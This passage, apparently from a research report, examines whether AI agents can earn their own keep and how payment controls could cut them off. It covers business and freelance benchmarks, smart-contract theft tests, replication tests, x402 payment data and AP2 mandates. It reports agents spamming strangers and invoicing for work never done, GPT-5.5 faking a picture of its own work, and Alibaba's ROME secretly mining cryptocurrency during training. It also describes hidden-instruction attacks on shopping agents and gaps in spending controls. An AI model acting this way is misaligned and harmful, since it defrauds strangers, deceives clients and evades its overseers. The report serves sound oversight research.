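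The project grew to seven machines, six models and more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, and notes that this is not profit. By the end of 2025, according to technews, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit. An office machine is a sheltered business, though, because its customers walk past it every day and someone else has already found the site.

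Customers who set out to exploit the agent did much more damage. The Wall Street Journal had one agent run a kiosk in its newsroom, starting with $1,000, and a second act as chief executive. Futurism reports that the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters manipulated the system into giving away all its stock.

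In April 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of two larger businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, largely because of rent and the wages of human staff, and a journalist who visited the shop found no customers. Andon Labs says the management has improved with each new model and expects both businesses to become profitable. They can stay open because the company covers their losses, but a self-funding agent with the same results would have had to close.

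### Businesses started from nothing

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets the agent choose even what business to start. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), they also received a US bank account, a debit card, card processing through the payment company Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could not use human help or send unsolicited messages to strangers. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds readily and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

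After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. They had made 12 sales for total revenue of $698, with Claude's businesses making 11 of the sales, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The average loss per business was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. Astra came first but sold nothing. It had calculated that doing nothing would yield the highest profit. Andon Labs attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

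Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, which leaves only $24 of its average loss for everything else. The losses therefore probably exclude most of the cost of running the model for three days. But three days is a very short time for a new shop to find buyers, especially if it is not allowed to write to anyone first. The average sale brought in about $58, so people would pay for some of what the agents offered, but too few turned up.

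Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) does report computing costs. In September the company gave seven models $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. They spent about $360 on purchases, and running them cost about $2,800, or some $133 per agent per day, although nearly all of them chose to sleep most of the time. Qu and colleagues mention a much cheaper model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, but an agent with no income cannot cover that either.

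These agents worked under looser rules than those Andon Labs set, and two of them abused strangers. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them bulk email. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many messages that its email providers blocked it. It then used Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Nobody paid, and the company cancelled the invoices. This is a small example of displacement, since the agent lost one channel and moved to another, where its behaviour was closer to fraud. It happened in a single run, and the block was on email, not money, so it is at most a hint of how an agent might respond to losing a bank account.

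### Freelance work

Most of those businesses failed because they had trouble finding customers. A freelance marketplace brings customers to the seller, but the agent still has to do the work well enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents can, using 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

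In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, completing projects worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5's initial score was 16.1%, based on the 218 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) notes that this score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects. Some of the progress since 2025 comes from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it until the second approves it or the budget runs out.

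Newer models are probably better still. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly (*We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the marks, but a client may refuse to pay for work of that standard.

Nobody pays the agents in the Remote Labor Index, but its figures allow a rough comparison of income with cost. Expected pay per attempt is the automation rate multiplied by the price of a project. The average price is $633 for all projects and $287 for the six that Manus completed, so the table gives figures for both. The last column shows the most the testers let an agent spend on each project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives this limit for the original tests.

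| Agent | Automation rate | Expected pay at $633 a project | Expected pay at $287 a project | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $7 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $18 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $24 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $45 | $150 |

An agent that spent up to its cap on every project would lose money in every case except Opus 4.8 at the higher price, which would gain about $3. Actual spending was lower, because the testers chose caps that most projects would not reach. The automation rate also exaggerates the financial progress, because expected pay rose about sixfold from Manus to Fable 5 while the cap rose fivefold.

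The table assumes that the agent gets every job it wants and that a rejected job has no further consequences. But Fable 5 would deliver about five unacceptable pieces of work for each acceptable one, and a marketplace might close its account over the complaints. It could do better by choosing its jobs. Agents in the 2025 tests did well at logos, sound editing, report writing and interactive charts. The Center for AI Safety also found that success does not fall as projects get longer, so the agent may be able to complete the better-paid ones.

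To pick jobs well, an agent needs to know when its work is good enough, and models are poor at this. An AI judge that had matched human verdicts on older models' work accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a picture of it. A client would discover the fakery on opening the file.

The index also leaves out finding clients and talking to them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents with better scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job.

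### Flaws in smart contracts

An AI agent could get money without customers by stealing it from smart contracts, which often hold money and may be emptied by a person or program that finds a flaw. In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a test built on 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models attacked copies of these contracts on a simulated blockchain. Together they broke into 207 and took a simulated $550 million. Many of the original thefts may have been described in the models' training data, so the results are more informative for contracts robbed after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took a simulated $4.6 million from those contracts.

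Anthropic also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, leaving a profit of $218. This is one of the few tests that measure both income and cost. The result is weak evidence for a forecast, since without either find the search would have made a large loss. A thief can also profit from a flaw only once, and a rival or the contract's owner may get to it first. But the models are a year old, and their successors are considerably stronger.

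This kind of income is harder to block than a shop's because it goes straight to a wallet, without passing through an acquiring bank or marketplace.

### Renting computers and passing identity checks

An agent that has earned money must still find someone who will sell it computing. RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, breaks self-replication down into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing, copying a model's weights, starting copies on other machines and keeping them running. The five models tested could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Ten attempts is generous for identity checks,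 because a bank that has rejected one suspicious application can examine the next more closely.

In December 2025 the institute reported that models' success rates in its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The tests use simplified environments, and the institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, but the models that reached 60% are also now a year old.

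The trials with real money provide little evidence about identity checks, because the organisers handled those checks in advance. Andon Labs supplied bank accounts and card processing, and Bottleneck Labs supplied an identity and access to payments. Neither took an account away to see how long the agent would need to replace it.

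## Records of agents earning and paying in the real world

Outside organised tests, the most complete records of agents' money are on public blockchains. Most of these records concern x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for web requests. They show a very large number of payments but little money in total, and much of that money returned to where it came from.

### What TRM Labs and Chainalysis counted

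The best-known figures come from the blockchain analysis companies TRM Labs and Chainalysis. TRM's *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) reports about 198.9 million settlements (completed payments) on the blockchains Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total and 26 cents on average. Chainalysis counted 138.5 million payments on Base alone by the end of September 2026, according to *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026).

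Neither total is a count of payments by AI agents. Hodge points out that a simple script paying through x402 leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent would. TRM therefore starts with every payment that a known facilitator submitted and then applies separate tests for agents. Chainalysis appears to treat use of the protocol as the sign of an agent. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that Chainalysis chose x402 because the protocol was built for commerce between agents. An earlier Chainalysis count covered wallets that interacted with x402, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

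Chainalysis also found that wallets now start spending much sooner after someone funds them. In late 2025 the median wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before paying for anything, but by the third quarter of 2026 the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets it tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this to suggest that developers now fund continuing work rather than one-off experiments. That may be right, but an operator who fills and empties many scripted wallets would produce the same pattern, and such wallets account for much of the traffic on Base.

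### Why the totals differ

TRM's figures cover two more blockchains than the Chainalysis figure. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million across all chains. That value is close to TRM's, but the number of payments is about 34 million lower.

Differences in counting rules probably explain much of the remaining difference. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, by 23 June 2026. That is almost as many as Chainalysis counted by the end of September, even though payments continued in between. In data from early August, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days. At that rate, Ling and colleagues' rule would have given roughly 175 million by the end of September,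 so Chainalysis must have left out some 37 million payments that the rule would have included. Ling and colleagues found 27.5 million payments in which a wallet paid itself. Leaving those out would account for most of the 37 million, though this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

Researchers need such rules because the request and "402" reply that distinguish an x402 purchase happen off the blockchain. Base records only an ordinary USDC transfer that the payer authorised by signature. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers submitted by a listed x402 facilitator. Looser rules include a lot of unrelated money. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted all signed USDC transfers on five blockchains in August 2026 and got a total of $2.59 billion. The Arbitrum blockchain accounted for 90% of that sum but only 1.9% of the payments.

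Published figures for agent payments in the same month can differ severalfold. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the industry, notes that Bloomberg reported $24 million over 30 days, using data from x402's own website, while a data company had found about $3 million.

### Money that goes in circles

An operator can make a service look popular by paying itself millions of times through x402. This costs the operator almost nothing because the facilitator pays the blockchain's fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million settlements came to about $355,583.

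Ling and colleagues looked for such traffic by tracing where the paying wallets got their money. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds, or whose addresses followed the same improbable pattern, and then checked whether payments left the group. In 21.2% of settlements, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a group that never paid anyone outside it. Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

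Another 63.8% of settlements took place inside linked groups that sent at least a little money outside the group. In one, an operator called lnpay gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's address, which sent 98% of the money back to its source. Only 15% of settlements reached someone outside any group that Ling and colleagues could identify.

The table uses their figures for the 280 days to 23 June 2026 to show how much the value of x402 on Base depends on the rule.

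| Counting rule | Value |
|---|---|
| All USDC sent by any address that ever submitted a signed transfer | $42.3 billion |
| All signed USDC transfers | $772 million |
| Signed transfers submitted by a listed x402 facilitator | $44.1 million |
| The same, without provably fictitious payments | $20.3 million |
| The same, without payments inside linked groups | $12.8 million |
| Only payments from outside a group to a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue | $187,861 |

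Payments inside a linked group may be genuine, because a company that runs wallets for real customers' agents may also fund them all from one account. The catalogue also leaves out private services. Ling and colleagues therefore conclude that genuine trade lies between $187,861 and $20.3 million, and that blockchain records cannot narrow the range.

### Which of the payers are agents

Hodge removed suspicious traffic from the TRM data with simpler rules, dropping self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total.

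Hodge then applied two tests to identify which payers were agents. A payer passes the permissive test if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents account for 7.5% of the remaining money (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict test.

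Under both tests, an agent has to vary its purchases to count as one, so an agent that buys the same search from the same supplier a thousand times counts as a script. Hodge accepts that this may understate agents' share. The permissive test could also overstate it, because a script can easily vary the amounts it pays. The register adds little evidence of trading, since joining it is voluntary and requires no trade. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains, but only 16,892 wallets that bought anything through x402 on Base in a month.

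Hodge estimates that agents spend between $5,000 and $11,000 a month. That would cover the running costs of 5 to 12 agents like the one in the worked example, which costs $30 a day. Even the permissive estimate, spread evenly over the period, would cover about 130.

Most of this money probably comes from developers rather than from agents' earnings. Grigera Naón explains that, in practice, a developer fills an agent's wallet with stablecoins, which the agent spends as it works. Freezing the wallet would stop the work for a time, but the developer could fill another.

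### What the sellers receive

To support itself through x402, an agent would have to be a seller, and sellers receive very little. Jin and colleagues found 84,314 addresses that received x402 payments on Base in 30 days, five times the number of buyers. The payments totalled $639,049, an average of about $7.60 per seller.

Ling and colleagues followed sellers over a longer period. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 paid services on Base, but they used only 811 receiving addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. The agent in the worked example would spend $100 in just over three days. Many of the sellers are companies rather than agents, so even fewer agents can have earned that much.

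There is some real demand. a16z crypto describes companies that sell web scraping (automated collection of data from websites) for a cent a query, or the use of a browser, to developers who want to try a tool without subscribing. FintecDaily reports that access to language models is the largest category, followed by data and search. But Hodge found that speculation made up most of the volume in late 2025, much of it apparently from people creating memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies). In the first half of 2026, most of the volume went to a single payment contract.

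Sellers may also earn by card or bank transfer, which leaves no public record. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026.

These records are also relevant to Denton's expectation that crypto payments will concentrate around a few intermediaries. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402's value was in USDC, which Circle can freeze. Ling and colleagues found that a single facilitator handled 63.5% of settlements on Base. Blocking x402 payments today would therefore require the help of only one or two companies. Sellers might still manage without them. Nobody has cut off a large group of sellers to see how many would change facilitator or accept another token, and the sums are so small that few sellers have had a reason to prepare.

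Monitoring only large payments would also miss most transactions. More than 87% of the payments that Chainalysis counted were for less than 10 cents, although payments above $1 made up 95% of the value. A bank that reviews only large transfers would not notice an agent making a million one-cent payments.

### Agents that trade

A trading agent needs no customers, so it could in principle earn far more than a seller on x402. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied projects that present themselves as AI investors in decentralised finance, or DeFi, where smart contracts replace banks and brokers. From about 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects, they identified 1,035 that traded or offered investment services, then examined ten prominent and varied ones more closely.

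Only three of the ten projects traded with pooled money. Two put money in passive schemes that pay a yield, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Even for the three that traded, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person started each trade, because a wallet's record is the same in both cases. They chose the ten by hand, so three in ten is not an estimate for the whole market. But developers of the two main frameworks for building such agents, ElizaOS and Virtuals, told them that truly autonomous trading was rare. The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

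Yu and colleagues then calculated gains and losses for 11 projects on Solana, a group that only partly overlaps with the ten. Each project had a treasury, which held its assets, and an associated token that the public could trade. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had a combined net gain of $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. The holders' combined gains had once exceeded $2.4 billion, but the tokens later fell by an average of 93% from their peaks. Among the wallets that made a profit, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains.

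The $34.3 million includes unsold tokens at their market price, so it is not income that the agents could have spent on computing. Many of these tokens trade so little that selling a large holding would push the price down. The calculation also treats a gift of tokens as a purchase at that day's price, so any later rise in its value counts as a trading profit. Eliza's treasury, by far the largest, peaked at $23 million and held only $138,957 in November 2025.

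Selling tokens brought in far more than the agents needed to earn by trading. The total value of the token of Axelrod, one of the three traders, peaked at $22.7 million, though Axelrod's treasury never held more than $2,244. An agent in that position would lose little if an exchange stopped it from trading, but much more if exchanges stopped listing its token, because its money comes from speculators. Closing the agent's card-processing account would make no difference, because the speculators already pay in cryptocurrency.

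These projects date from late 2024 and 2025, and current models are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to how well an agent would trade today. Proving who started a trade is still just as hard.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is probably the best-known agent to have acquired a fortune, and hardly any of it came from work. It is a language model that Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, set up to post on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year someone else launched GOAT, a memecoin based on the agent's jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and enthusiasts sent some to its wallet. The price rose, and for a time the agent's holding was worth more than $1 million.

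Andreessen's bitcoin was a gift, although Yu and colleagues call it a private investment. The GOAT tokens were gifts too, but speculation gave them most of their value. Yu and colleagues put the agent's assets at $17,485 by November 2025, and its treasury had lost money overall. Holders of GOAT were $24.1 million ahead as a group, but just over half of them had lost money. The agent's trading record is largely self-reported, because dashboards and posts describe the trades without giving an address where readers can check them.

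A bank could not have blocked any of this income. Persuading Ayrey to turn the agent off would have been simpler, since his name was public and he controlled the system.

### Spore.fun and Conway Research's automatons

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Spore.fun, a project started in late 2024 that tried to make agents' survival depend on their income. Each agent ran in sealed hardware, issued its own token on a public launch site and had to pay for its server from the proceeds. Agents whose tokens sold well could create offspring, and those that ran out of money shut down. Because all the income came from speculation, a fall in demand for new tokens would threaten every agent at once, regardless of the quality of its work.

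Conway Research, a start-up, released open-source agents called automatons in February 2026. Each has its own wallet and buys computing with USDC. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and does less, and it stops at zero. An automaton with money to spare can start and fund a copy of itself. The developers intended automatons to earn by selling useful services, but a person writes the first instructions and usually supplies the first money. A balance above zero is not evidence that an automaton has earned money, because its owner can add more.

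Both designs build the break-even condition into software and make an agent more sensitive to a loss of income than an ordinary business with a patient owner. Switching to a cheaper model reduces the effect of that loss on an automaton, as lower running costs did in the worked example. Neither design is proof that an agent can earn enough to cover its costs. Both projects were running by April 2026, when Qu and colleagues still knew of no fully self-sustaining agent.

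### Seventy-nine days of losses

The closest thing to a record of demonetisation is one agent's own log. According to the log, the agent spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days while platforms closed its accounts. It spent $30 a day, the same as in the worked example, and earned about 63 cents a day. Even if all $50 came from customers rather than from gifts or speculation, somebody else had to cover the remaining $2,320.

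The figures are self-reported, and they cannot show how much harm the closures did because there is no similar agent that kept its accounts for comparison. Even if the closures cut the agent's income by nine-tenths, it would have earned only about $6 a day without them, well short of its costs. The log does show that an agent can keep running for months after losing accounts if a sponsor pays.

The best comparable result on the other side comes from the developer mentioned earlier, whose agent earned about $200 in a week from blog posts. That is almost $29 a day, nearly enough to cover the same costs, but the figure is self-reported and comes from one good week. All the money came from a single platform's payment scheme, so that platform could have ended the income by closing one account.

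### The Alibaba model that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how a model called ROME began to acquire money without a wallet, a product or an instruction to earn. A team at Alibaba was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever leads to success. The tasks involved writing and running code on Alibaba's cloud computers.

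One morning the cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. But the violations kept returning, so they compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the model was using tools and running code. The model had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address, and it had used graphics processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been asked to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

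The team attributes this to side effects of training a model to use tools freely. Their account does not establish that the model had a lasting aim of becoming rich or that it spent any coins, and they do not say how much the mining earned. The developer is also reporting on its own systems, but the match between the firewall's alerts and the training logs is much stronger evidence than a model's statement about its intentions would be.

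Mining turns computing directly into money. A computer does calculations that help maintain a blockchain and earns new coins in return. Mining involves no customer whose bank could decline the sale and no marketplace that could close an account. Small miners usually share their rewards through a mining pool, which could refuse to pay one of them, but only if it could recognise that miner. Mined coins also have no issuer, such as Circle, that could freeze them. Controls on money would apply only later, when somebody tried to exchange the coins or spend them with a company that checks its customers.

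The mining also did not need to cover its costs. Alibaba was paying for the processors and electricity, so any coins would have been a gain for whoever received them. The company could detect the mining because it controlled the machines and monitored their network traffic. The owner of a rented server who monitors it less closely might first notice the mining from a higher electricity bill.

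## Tests of the payment controls built for AI agents

Most agents with money spend what a person has given them, and payment companies have built controls for this kind of spending. An owner can limit what an agent buys, a merchant can check which agent it is dealing with, and a registry can link the agent to a responsible person. These controls are mainly meant to protect owners and merchants from mistakes and theft. They would constrain an agent that harms other people only if the agent had to use them and their limits covered whatever made the agent harmful.

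### One purchase under Google's AP2

Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. A second version, released in April 2026, covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. AP2 supports cards first, with bank transfers and digital currencies planned. Working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing to develop it.

The protocol uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. An open mandate sets limits in advance, and a closed mandate authorises one purchase at its final price. Each has a checkout version for the merchant and a payment version for the payment companies.

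An example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows an agent to spend up to $200 at one named shop within an hour. The agent then buys something for $199. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, shows them to the user and obtains a signature. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
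2. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout with the items and the price.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for $199 and signs them with its own key. Each contains a code computed from the checkout, which ties it to that checkout alone.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the user's card details, compares the payment mandate with the user's limits and issues a credential for this purchase.
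5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. The payment then goes through.

Changing one detail at a time shows where the purchase would stop.

| Change | Who must refuse |
|---|---|
| The price is $201 | Credential provider |
| The money would go to a different shop | Credential provider |
| The hour has passed | Credential provider |
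| The goods fall outside the user's limits | Merchant |
| The credential belongs to another checkout | Merchant's payment processor |

These checks must run as ordinary code, which the agent cannot persuade, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. But they only compare the purchase with what the user signed, so a user can sign a valid mandate for everything needed to send spam.

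### Card credentials, wallet limits and registration

AP2 does not establish who the agent is. According to Eco, a payments vendor, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent by adding a signature to each request the agent sends to a website. The merchant's server can check the signature and then serve the agent or turn it away.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token that replaces the card number and works only within limits the agent's owner has set. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* that the card network still authorises each payment separately.

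Denton's two-tier financial system depends on banks knowing when an agent is paying. According to PayPal, the payment mandate in AP2's first version shows the issuing bank and the card network whether an agent is paying and whether the user was present.

Many of these products are new. Visa and Mastercard released tools for managing the risks of agents in September 2026 (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, 2026). In November, Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Many shoppers are still reluctant to let an agent make the final decision (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026). As a result, everyday use has produced little evidence so far.

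Wallets can have their own limits. Zhang and colleagues describe several types. The simplest restrict which smart contract functions an agent may use. Others cap each payment or restrict who may receive it, and the most elaborate take earlier payments into account, for example through a running total. A wallet that is itself a smart contract can check every payment before releasing the money, without help from a bank. But the owner chooses the limits and can use a wallet that has none.

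"Know your agent" registration adapts banks' identity checks on customers. In the version Mao and colleagues propose, the person who deploys an agent passes an identity check, and their legal identity is then tied to the agent's digital identifier. The payment service Skyfire already links agents' identities and credentials to a directory of services. If an agent were tied to a legal identity, a bank could trace a harmful payment to a person and refuse that person's next agent as well. A signature alone is not enough for this. Zhang and colleagues warn that verifying a key does not establish whether the intended agent used it or who is responsible.

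### What reviews and tests have found

Mao and colleagues published the broadest review in 2026. They searched two academic databases with 23 phrases and kept 37 works, then added 105 others, including protocol documents and industry reports. From these they derived 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a payment system can cause harm in another. In the most direct route, hostile text in something the agent reads, such as a news article, leads to a payment. Published attacks support that route, but the review calls three of the 12 more speculative because they lack direct evidence. It also found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026, so the protocol's security existed mostly as requirements in its documents.

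In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent using the first version of AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, clearly against the user's request in six. In two of ten further trials, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another person's data.

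The signatures remained valid because the manipulation happened before anyone signed. A user who looked at the basket could still have rejected the shoes, since this version of the test required user approval. Ten trials are enough to distinguish none from all, but the figure of two in ten is very uncertain. The model is also old, and current ones may resist the manipulation better.

AP2's second version lets the user leave before the agent shops, so the user no longer gets a last look at the purchase. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to this version and rated eight as high. They found no complete public deployment, so they built a testbed with five kinds of system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. In one scenario, a user wanted to spend at most $50 on a camera. A merchant's misleading terms led the agent to request a limit of $80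 and no restriction on who received the money. The user approved because no warning appeared, and the later checks passed because the purchase matched the signed mandate.

Aviv and colleagues recommend using fixed code outside the language model to compare the requested limits with the user's instructions. Their ratings are for the worst case, in which no such defences are in place.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for flaws using mathematical models instead of running agents. They modelled AP2, x402, the Machine Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles checkout through merchants' existing systems, and used a program called Tamarin to search for permitted steps that together broke a security rule. Of 86 cases, 46 matched known problems or served as calibration, and 40 produced new findings, ten of them in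 AP2. In one, a program that loses a reply and tries again can have the same spending counted twice, although each step is valid.

Programmers may add checks that a specification lacks, so Jiang and colleagues tested their 13 new x402 findings on three implementations. All 13 occurred in Coinbase's. Five also occurred in the other two, which blocked two more and lacked the features needed for the remaining six. The researchers caution that their count of 40 is not a count of demonstrated weaknesses in live systems.

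All of these studies are about protecting honest users and merchants. None measured how much harm the controls prevent when a registered agent has a harmful owner, or what an agent does after its payments are refused. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about demonetisation, though they are good evidence that a valid mandate can misrepresent what its user wanted.

### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

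The $200 limit in AP2's example applies to a single payment. If the owner let the agent make unlimited payments under that limit, ten purchases of $199 would all pass and cost $1,990. AP2 has a separate budget limit for repeated payments. With a budget of $1,000, the first five purchases would pass, for a total of $995, and the sixth would fail because it would raise the total to $1,194.

A budget is harder to enforce than a cap because it requires a record of every earlier payment. Farigate, a small vendor, states in its documentation that its software for checking AP2 mandates records budgets but does not yet enforce them. Simultaneous requests are also a problem because each may be approved against the same remaining money. *AESP* (2026) proposes a system that reserves the amount of each request before considering the next. However, the system approves a payment if any one of the owner's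 policies allows it, so a loose policy can override a strict one.

Limits on individual agents also fail to limit a group's total spending. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which may order up to $50,000 of goods, and an accepted total exposure of $250,000 a day. When one event prompts all the agents to buy at once, every order is within its own limit, but the total is $600,000, or 2.4 times what the company accepts.

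An agent can do harm even within a perfectly enforced limit on its total spending. Suppose it rents a server for $60, subscribes to a bulk email service for $45 and buys a list of addresses for $80. These three ordinary purchases total $185 and together equip it to send spam. A bank could notice this only if it saw all three and had some idea of their purpose. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future systems take into account how much an agent has spent, how often and with whom, and tighten its permissions when its behaviour changes.

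A limit on total spending could still slow an agent that copies itself. The agent in the worked example spends $30 a day on running costs and earns enough to buy a $200 copy every 20 days. A budget of $1,000 a month would leave it about $100 after running costs, enough for one copy every two months. A $200 cap on each payment would not slow it, because a copy costs no more than that.

*APEX* (2026) reports that a spending policy with a daily limit reduced spending by 27.3%, or $150, in a test where 52.8% of the agents' requests succeeded. The policy rejected the rest for exceeding the budget, regardless of their purpose. The test therefore shows that a daily limit can reduce a faulty agent's spending, but not that it can identify harmful purchases.

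### Limits on earning

All eight types of limit in AP2's payment mandate apply to money going out. They cover the amount, the total, the payee, the card or account, the payment service, the date, repetition and the link to a particular checkout. An agent with a budget of $20 a day could still receive $40 a day and save the other $20. If it earned the money by fraud, its victims would lose as much as they would without the budget.

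A spending limit acts on the cost side of the break-even condition. An agent that needs $30 a day to run at full speed cannot do so if it may spend only $20, however much it has saved. But the owner sets that limit, and may be the person profiting. Acquiring banks, marketplaces, wallet providers and off-ramps could limit income without the owner's consent if they knew that an agent was receiving it. AP2 does little to help them find out, because the payee record in its examples contains an identifier, a name and a website, but nothing to show whether an agent runs the shop.

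*TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry that records the wallet address where each agent receives payments. The registry is meant to help customers find and pay agents, but an investigator could also use the address to add up an agent's income. An agent could hide income by taking payment at another address.

### Which agents would enrol

A drifting agent is the most likely to enrol, because its lawful owner wants its purchases to go through and has no reason to hide. But the owner may not learn that a payment was refused, because under AP2 the refusal notice goes to the shopping agent and the specification does not require anyone to tell the user.

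Someone who runs an agent for illicit profit gains little by registering it under their own name. They could use a false or borrowed identity, or work through a business that has already enrolled. Aviv and colleagues found that when an agent buys through a marketplace, the signed record may identify the marketplace but not the seller behind it.

An undirected agent has nobody to pass an identity check or sign a new mandate for it, but it might still hold credentials from a former owner. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows but does not require an expiry date. A forgotten mandate could therefore remain usable until its budget ran out or the bank cancelled the card.

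### Refusing agents that are not registered

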